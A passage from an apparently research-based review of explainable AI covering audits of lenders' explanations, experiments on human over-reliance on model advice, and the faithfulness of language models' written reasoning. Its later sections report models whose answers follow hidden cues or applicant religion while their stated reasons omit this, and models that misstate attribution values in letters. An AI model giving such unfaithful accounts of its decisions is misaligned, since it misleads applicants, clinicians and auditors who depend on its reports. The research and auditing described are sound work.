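Real loan data may be easier to audit than this example. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think Anchors explanations, which deliberately cover as many cases as possible, can be both useful and auditable on tables with few inputs. Their result does not cover SHAP, because a SHAP value does not come with a region or a rule, but this also leaves borrowers with no stated rule to compare with their own decisions. Even a successful audit would show only that the rules match the model near the explained cases, and the lender could still have selected them to mislead in another way.

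### Testing the model directly

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can run the model on cases they choose no longer needs the lender's explanations. That auditor could assemble an independent set of applicants and compare outcomes between groups.

In the part-time example, the auditor would change the sex on each application and find that no score changed, which rules out direct use of sex. Comparing approval rates would then reveal the ratio of 0.71. Changing the work history would raise the score from 0.40 to 0.80, showing that work history is the proxy. To judge whether the lender could defend using it, the auditor would also need repayment records, which can't be obtained by running the model. Bordt and colleagues accept that researchers still need to work out which legal questions an auditor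 can answer with this kind of access.

If the model has a hundred inputs, the auditor could use SHAP values, averaged by sex, to decide which ones to test first. Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation methods, but insist that the auditor, not the lender, should design and run them. The auditor might run the same SHAP calculation the lender uses for its letters, but the lender could not choose which results the auditor saw.

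Bordt and colleagues see only one solution for anyone unwilling to leave lenders any discretion over explanations, which is to forbid black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. This would remove the need to check whether a separate explanation was accurate, but not the need to compare outcomes. For example, the part-time model has only one input and anyone can read it, but a reader could not tell that it approves women at 0.71 times the rate of men without knowing how many women and men have worked part-time.

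## Whether explanations help people rely on a model the right amount

When a model only gives advice, a doctor, loan officer or judge has to decide when to follow it. Developers hope that explanations will help, because a user who sees a strange reason might suspect that the answer is wrong. Researchers usually test this by giving one group a model's advice and another group the same advice with explanations. Many then compare only how often each group reaches the correct decision, but that figure can rise even if nobody gets better at telling good advice from bad.

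### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model's advice, and the model is right in 80 cases. At first she accepts 80 percent of the right advice and 80 percent of the wrong advice. When she rejects wrong advice she is correct, because only one other answer is possible. Explanations then make her more trusting, and she accepts 90 percent of each.

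| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right in 80 cases, user accepts 80 percent | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Model right in 80 cases, user accepts 90 percent | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Model right in 40 cases, user accepts 80 percent | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Model right in 40 cases, user accepts 90 percent | 36 | 6 | 42 |

With the better model, she makes six more correct decisions, even though her over-reliance (the share of wrong advice she accepts) rises from 80 to 90 percent. With the worse model, the same change in behaviour leads her to make two fewer correct decisions.

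In general, let r be the share of cases in which the model is right, a the share of right advice the user accepts, and b the share of wrong advice she accepts. Her share of correct decisions is

$$ra+(1-r)(1-b)$$

Suppose a model advises on yes-or-no decisions and is right a fraction r of the time, and a user accepts a fraction a of its right advice and b of its wrong advice. If an explanation raises a and b by the same amount d, the share of her decisions that are correct changes by (2r − 1)d, which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. Her judgement improves only if the gap between a and b widens. If she accepted 90 percent of right advice and 50 percent of wrong advice, she would make 82 correct decisions out of 100 with a model that is right 80 percent of the time, and 66 with one that is right 40 percent of the time.

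The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why researchers need to report a and b separately. Natural-language explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers presented the advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers caution against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

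Some of the favourable medical evidence leaves the same doubt. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' performance, defined as agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. If most of the recommendations were correct, clinicians could have raised that score just by accepting more of them. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, so the study could not detect over-reliance.

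### Anaesthetists and low blood oxygen

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, tested a system called Prescience, which predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low. It gives a risk and displays the factors that raised or lowered it, such as a high body mass index or shallow breaths. The team replayed recorded surgeries to five practising anaesthetists, who estimated the risk for 198 patients at the start of an operation and at 523 moments during surgery. Each anaesthetist had the system's help with about half of the cases. The average AUCs were:

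| | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen at any time in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Low oxygen within five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists did much better with the system, but the study cannot show that the explanations were the reason. Nobody saw the predicted risk without an explanation, so the prediction alone might have produced the whole gain. The system alone also did better than the anaesthetists using it. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the anaesthetists moved their estimate away from the system's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. They could therefore have improved just by copying the system's prediction more closely.

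The team estimated that Prescience could help anaesthetists anticipate 30 percent of low-oxygen episodes, up from 15 percent now, but it based this estimate on only five doctors watching recordings. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026), a review of research up to March 2026, reports that hospitals still rarely use such models at the bedside and that evidence from prospective trials is lacking.

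A study of 35 neurosurgeons included the comparison missing from the Prescience experiment. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, each surgeon read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and a saliency map. Accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the prediction alone. The same review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias.

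### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect patients from a faulty model. They showed some faulty advice to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician reviewed short case descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

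The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without a model, and 73.0 percent of their judgements were correct. They then diagnosed six more patients, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw image explanations.

| Model shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
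|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model mainly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients did not have, and the explanations did little to prevent this, though they should have made the bias easy to spot. Some showed that the model focused on low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

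With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment does not rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have cancelled the harm from the bias. The clinicians were answering a web survey and were younger than average. Radiologists might have understood the images better.

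Other medical research is broadly consistent with this result. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found that clinicians' attitude to AI and whether the AI was correct had more consistent effects than explanations or clinicians' expertise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect.

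### Explanations compared with a confidence level

A confidence level is a simpler guide to when to follow a model. Suppose the model that is right in 80 of 100 cases reports well-calibrated confidence of 95 percent in 60 cases and 57.5 percent in the other 40. It is then right in 57 of the first group and 23 of the second. A user who is right 70 percent of the time on her own in both groups should accept the model's advice in the first group and decide the second herself. She would make 57 + 28 = 85 correct decisions, compared with 80 if she always followed the model. She needs no explanation to do this, but she does need to know how accurate she is without the model.

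Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations add anything to such a figure. They had noticed that in each of the earlier studies that credited explanations with improving people's accuracy, the model alone was more accurate than people using it, so people could have improved just by deferring to it more. In one of these studies, where people had to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, people with the model 74.6 percent, and the model alone 87.0 percent.

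The team therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered reasoning questions from a law school entrance exam. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer, and those judging reviews earned another for beating the model.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent, better than either alone. When the researchers also highlighted the words LIME identified as most influential, people reached 88 percent, which was not significantly different. The results were the same on the other two tasks. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve on LIME's highlights.

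On the beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. To be more accurate, a user who doubts the model also has to find the right answer.

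The confidence figures were useful partly because the researchers had recalibrated them on the review tasks, where the network's raw figures were unreliable.

### Readable models and unusual apartments

Rudin's alternative, a model that people can read, removes doubts about whether an explanation is faithful, but its users still have to notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always predicted the same price.

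People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. Following the predictions more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

Seeing the formula made people worse at catching one serious error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to that price than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with typical American prices.

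Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the formula to notice the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note pointing out that the combination of rooms was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

The participants in the apartment experiments were members of the public making quick estimates with no prior knowledge of the model. The doctors who inspected Caruana's pneumonia model had time to study each curve before anyone used the model on a patient. The apartment experiments are therefore evidence against expecting busy users to catch errors by reading a formula, but not against having experts review the formula beforehand. They also suggest that a hospital should flag unusual patients separately.

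### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to have people make their own judgement first. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the price before seeing the model's prediction, those who saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes better than in the two earlier experiments. This comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment because different people took part and the procedure differed in other ways.

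Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which includes measures such as making people wait before they see an AI's explanation. It made people rely less on the AI's incorrect predictions but also on its correct ones, according to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People also did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a hospital might struggle to persuade its staff to keep using such a design.

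*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) found a similar trade-off in an experiment where some participants saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it. When they did not ask, they made fewer errors when the AI was wrong and more when it was right. When they asked, they were more likely to follow the advice than people who saw it from the start, whether or not it was correct. None of the delayed forms of advice significantly improved overall performance.

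Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on which mistake is more common. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which people ignored useful advice more often than they followed bad advice. Making those users more sceptical would probably lower their accuracy.

### Answers that people can check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, so over-reliance is not simply the result of bias. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

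Researchers tested the effect of explanations on 731 people, using a simulated AI that suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, people who saw the path accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who did not, but on the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, they accepted fewer. Following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less work than solving a maze of that size. Explanations that were harder to check, such as paths written out as "left, up, right", reduced over-reliance less. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

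This account fits several other results. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people trace a chatbot's statements about data back to the underlying analysis. Compared with no explanation, the citations led people to rate correct statements as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. Appropriate reliance requires this pattern, though the experiments measured people's beliefs rather than their decisions.

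Similar past cases can also give people something to check. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tabular data and one with text, in which non-experts saw either saliency explanations or similar examples. Only the examples improved overall performance. Examples may help because, unlike saliency explanations, they are evidence about the world rather than about the model.

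Feature attributions are harder to use this way. In the maze study, a path through a wall always meant the answer was wrong. A loan officer who sees a SHAP value of −0.225 for debt can check whether the applicant's debt is high, but that doesn't show whether the applicant would repay the loan.

The same difficulty may explain why the highlighted bones did not help the clinicians in Jabbour's study. A model that predicts pneumonia from bone density is using bad evidence, but the patient may still have pneumonia. A clinician who notices the bad evidence has to diagnose the patient without the model's help, so the explanation saves no work.

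### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as doctors and lenders often do, this loss was 0.27.

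Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to these results, which depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of the pooled papers illustrate this pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
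| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |
| Identifying birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves or the AI. Explanations might still help in some settings and harm in others, and an average over many experiments could hide this. The team thinks such differences probably exist but had too few studies to detect them.

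Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. It had covered 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation.

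That finding could arise if explanations made people accept the AI's advice more often without improving their judgement. The AI was usually better than people in the pooled decision tasks, so anything that made people follow it more would increase the gain. The researchers call the comparison exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the result may not apply to a typical credit score.

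### Expertise and visible mistakes

Research seems divided on whether explanations help people with less expertise. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experienced ones no significant benefit. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on tutoring decisions, also concludes that explanations can help novices in particular. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which lay people and primary care doctors saw explanations for skin diagnoses. The lay people followed the AI more uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting incorrect advice.

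These findings can all be true. Novices have more to gain from following a model that is usually right, so an explanation that makes them more trusting raises their average accuracy. Experts gain less because they would have got many of the same cases right without the model. But the added trust also lowers novices' accuracy when the model is wrong. A hospital that introduced explanations to help junior doctors would therefore need to check their accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong, as well as their average accuracy.

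A person also has to be able to recognise an error. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people working alone would have correctly judged most of the book reviews that the model got wrong. On that task, explaining the model's answer made people about 5 percent more accurate when the model was wrong, whereas on beer reviews and exam questions it made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that people saw the model make obvious mistakes on book reviews and learned to rely on it less.

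Explanations can sometimes help lay readers correct their own errors. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people interpreting radiology reports sometimes changed a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the explanation for the AI's incorrect prediction. Such an explanation directs attention to evidence in the report that people can interpret for themselves.

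Doctors may learn about a model's errors more slowly than the book-review result suggests. Participants in that experiment found out immediately whether each answer was correct. A doctor may wait days for an outcome, and a lender may wait years. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a set of experiments from 2026, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions even when outcomes were available. The researchers did not say whether the AI had been validated, and participants probably assumed it had.

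### Loan officers and judges

Field studies of lending and bail mostly examine whether people should override a score, not whether an explanation helps them do it, but they show where useful overrides come from. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, such as impressions that are hard to record in a database.

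Judges show a similar pattern. In one American city, judges could see a pretrial risk score, a recommendation and reports on the information behind them, such as prior arrests and age at first arrest. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they could overrule the recommendation, so access to the inputs was evidently not enough for most of them to improve on it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes research on the minority of judges who did better. Facts from case reports that the algorithm lacked, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, helped predict their decisions, but not those of the judges who did worse.

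An explanation could help someone who has this kind of private information, much as a counterfactual can help a borrower spot a wrong entry in her file. If a loan officer knows that the model counted an applicant's high debt against her, a letter showing that she has just paid it off is a good reason to override the refusal.

People may not seek out explanations even when explanations would be useful. In the *Preference for Explainable AI* experiments, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's default predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. They undervalued explanations even when these complemented their own information and made their decisions more accurate.

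Participants also responded to explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these covered only financial factors. If a bank ties its officers' pay to repayment and leaves explanations optional, the officers may not look for evidence of discrimination.

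A simple instruction can change how loan officers use AI advice. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment at a lender in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

The effect of a risk score on judges' decisions depends heavily on the setting. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes two field studies. In Virginia, higher risk scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions. Judges who received it followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, but they might have made many of the same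 decisions without it.

Judges may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it. Even an exact explanation of how the algorithm weighed the defendant's record would not remove that incentive.

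## Explanations given by language models

Most of the models discussed so far return a score or a category, and a separate method explains it. A language model can read a loan file or patient record, recommend a decision and write reasons for it. It can also turn another model's SHAP values into a letter. Evite and colleagues report that financial firms are trying this for call-centre staff, compliance officers and client managers. In either case, the text may not describe what produced the decision.

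Lenders must still explain their refusals truthfully, although American bank supervisors left generative AI out of their guidance on model risk.

### Reasoning, justifications and narratives

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each piece of text a model produces depends on the text before it, so the chain can change the answer. A chain that does so is part of how the model decides, although Moshkovitz and colleagues list chains of thought among post-hoc methods. A chain is faithful if it contains the considerations that led to the answer. It is not fully faithful if the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote, or if something left out of the chain also affected the answer.

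A user can also ask a model to justify an answer it has already given. This justification is post-hoc, since it cannot have influenced the answer. It is faithful only if it gives the reasons that produced the answer, and a model can write a convincing justification that gives different reasons.

A narrative about another model's attributions is also post-hoc, with an extra step, because the language model describes the SHAP values, which in turn describe the scoring model. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* checks whether each narrative correctly states an input's value, the direction of its effect and its rank. In the loan example, a correct letter would tell the refused applicant that her debt is high, that this lowered her score, and that it mattered more than her low income. Even a correct letter would repeat any fault in the SHAP values, such as a ranking that changes from one run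 to the next.

### Cues that change the answer

Nobody can look up the true reason for a language model's answer, so researchers test its explanations by giving it a reason to change its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

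According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 and found that cues shifted models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains that left out the cue tended to be longer than chains that mentioned it.

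Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. Among the types of cue, it was lowest, at 35.5 percent, for a statement that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader criterion for acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference.

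The measured rate depends heavily on the criterion. For the professor cue, an automated judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on the cue gave a rate of 53.9 percent, while a method that also accepted matching keywords gave 97.3 percent.

Young also counted keywords separately in the reasoning and the final answer. About 87.5 percent of the reasoning chains mentioned the cue, but only 28.6 percent of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An auditor who could read the reasoning would find most of the cues that a customer who saw only the answer would miss.

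### Medical questions and loan applications

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions, with and without a hint naming a wrong answer.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Fall in accuracy with the wrong hint | Answers that matched the wrong hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 percent | 65 points | 74 percent | Almost none |
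| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 percent | 69 points | 80 percent | 51 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 percent | 74 points | 85 percent | Almost none |

The hint stated which option was correct, so it was blunter than most cues in a patient's record. But a doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis could get the same diagnosis back, supported by the patient's symptoms, and take it for an independent second opinion. The researchers searched for set phrases to detect mentions of the hint, so they may have missed subtle ones.

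Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10 percent of these deletions changed the answer, which they take as likely evidence that the stated steps often do not drive the answer. This evidence is weaker than that from the hint test, because a case description often contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and a model that uses all of them can reach the same answer when one is missing.

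Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested loan decisions with subtler cues. They used up to 2,500 synthetic applications, each in two versions that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's sex or religion. They looked for differences that changed the approval rate but that the model cited as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the two versions got different decisions.

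Five of the seven models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often and cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the flipped decisions. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio.

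The rejected applicant would get a lawful reason based on a correct figure and would see nothing in the text to prompt a comparison with the other version. An auditor who can run the model on altered applications could find the difference.

Such an auditor still needs to know what to alter. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 applications and propose features to test. They found that two models favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. When they planted secret biases in a model, their method found 85 percent of them. The method cannot find a bias if the language model does not propose the relevant feature.

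### Incomplete reasoning and necessary reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can omit a cue and still be faithful in what it includes, because any short text has to leave out much of a model's computation. They replaced each chain that had failed the cue test with three dots, which changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many of their settings. Some of the failed chains had therefore affected the answer.

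They also generated many chains for each question. With the professor cue, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the cue at least once in 16 attempts. For cues hidden in formatting or data tags, extra attempts made little difference.

This objection to calling all such reasoning false is fair, but it helps a borrower less. She gets one letter, and it may omit the factor she needs to contest the refusal. American law also prohibits a lender that uses a scoring system from leaving out a principal reason.

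Another reply is that cue tests use questions a model could answer without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Arcuschin and colleagues, distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. If a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write those steps down, and a reader can check them. For example, a model may need to write down monthly totals to work out from two years of bank statements whether a self-employed borrower can afford a loan. A loan officer could then find a wrong total and see how it affected the conclusion.

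Arcuschin and colleagues accept that a model may need written reasoning for a hard task, but point out that this reasoning may be incomplete. A model could add up the statements correctly and still treat the same total more leniently for one applicant than another. Many credit decisions rest on a couple of dozen facts, which a model may be able to weigh without written steps.

Some evidence suggests that a cue can take effect before the reasoning starts. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Before the model had written a word, the probes predicted its use of a cue about as well as a monitor that read the whole chain of thought.

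### Predicting a model from its explanation

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that cue tests become less useful as models get better at resisting cues, though the wrong hints in the medical test still changed most answers. They propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model explains that it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

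Let a₀ be the observer's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ the accuracy with it. Their measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on cases from health, business and ethics, with other language models as observers. The explanations reduced the observers' prediction errors by 11 to 37 percent. A 30 percent reduction, for example, would raise an observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent. But in 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

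The team then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. These substitutes kept 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another capable model could supply without access to the first model's workings. The small remaining advantage suggests that models have some information about themselves. The experiment does not show how much the explanations would help a human reader.

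### Turning SHAP values into prose

A language model must be given the attributions to report them. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, gave three models the ranking of inputs behind individual credit scores and asked them to repeat it. Across 3,000 attempts, the models made one error, a wrong input name.

The researchers then withheld the ranking and asked the language models for the four most important of 24 inputs. For a complex credit model, the answers matched between 10 and 23 percent of the true top four. Picking four inputs at random would match about 17 percent. Showing the language models two worked examples raised the match to between 20 and 38 percent. A bank that asked a chatbot to explain a score without giving it the attributions would therefore send out reasons that were often wrong.

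Geng and colleagues tested lists, but models make more errors when they have to turn a list into a narrative. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, five language models each wrote narratives about 400 adverse decisions in credit, education and employment. Each prompt included the three most important inputs and their SHAP values.

| Language model | Correct values | Correct directions | Correct ranks |
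|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 percent | 98.6 percent | 92.4 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 percent | 94.4 percent | 90.6 percent |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 percent | 89.7 percent | 80.5 percent |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 percent | 71.2 percent | 72.5 percent |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 percent | 76.2 percent | 72.8 percent |

Each letter has three inputs, so even at the best model's rate for directions, up to four letters in 100 would contain a wrong direction.

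In 86 percent of the errors about direction, the narrative cited a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the adverse decision. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini always described it as a disadvantage. *How good is my story?* (2024) had already found signs that language models "correct" SHAP values that look unreasonable.

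These errors are hard to catch because they sound plausible. A loan officer who checked letters against expert knowledge might approve the false one and question the true one. An applicant who believed the false letter might open a checking account and reduce her chances of getting a loan.

Narratives can also include reasons that the scoring model never used. GPT-4o mini wrote to some students that their poor health could harm their results, although the prompt specified that the scoring model had not used health. Leaving health out of the prompt removed almost all of these remarks.

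A lender can automatically check a narrative against the SHAP table, but a chain of thought has no such table to check it against. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model extracts the values, directions and ranks from a draft. The system then compares them with the table and sends any errors back for correction.

A language model's explanation can help a doctor check a prediction only if it describes the model that made the prediction. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) presents a diabetes tool in which a language model can reword LIME's output for a doctor, using medical reference texts. The language model also makes its own prediction and explains it. The tool shows the doctor that explanation whenever the prediction matches the original model's, which happened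 in 82 percent of cases. But two models can make the same prediction for different reasons, so the explanation may be accurate for the language model and still not describe how the original model reached its prediction.

Mannocci and colleagues cite a pilot study in which users preferred narratives to SHAP plots, but people can prefer a narrative without being able to tell whether it is true. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, five physicians and ten lay people rated three models' answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, while the lay readers found all three models about equally trustworthy. The groups were small and rated medical answers, not narratives of attributions, but the result is a reason to test whether customers notice errors in such letters before sending them out.

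### Attributions and internal methods for language models

Researchers have also applied SHAP to language models that make financial predictions themselves. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared SHAP values for loan and bankruptcy predictions with the models' own accounts of how each input affected those predictions. On average, the two agreed only slightly more than half the time. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) used SHAP for the same kind of audit. These comparisons can cast doubt on a model's own account, but SHAP is an imperfect standard because its values depend on how it fills in missing inputs.

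Other methods examine the model's internal activity. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates the activity in each layer into words as the model writes its reasoning, then trains a classifier to recognise when the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The method is general and was not designed for credit or medicine. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a bank or hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet usually lacks.
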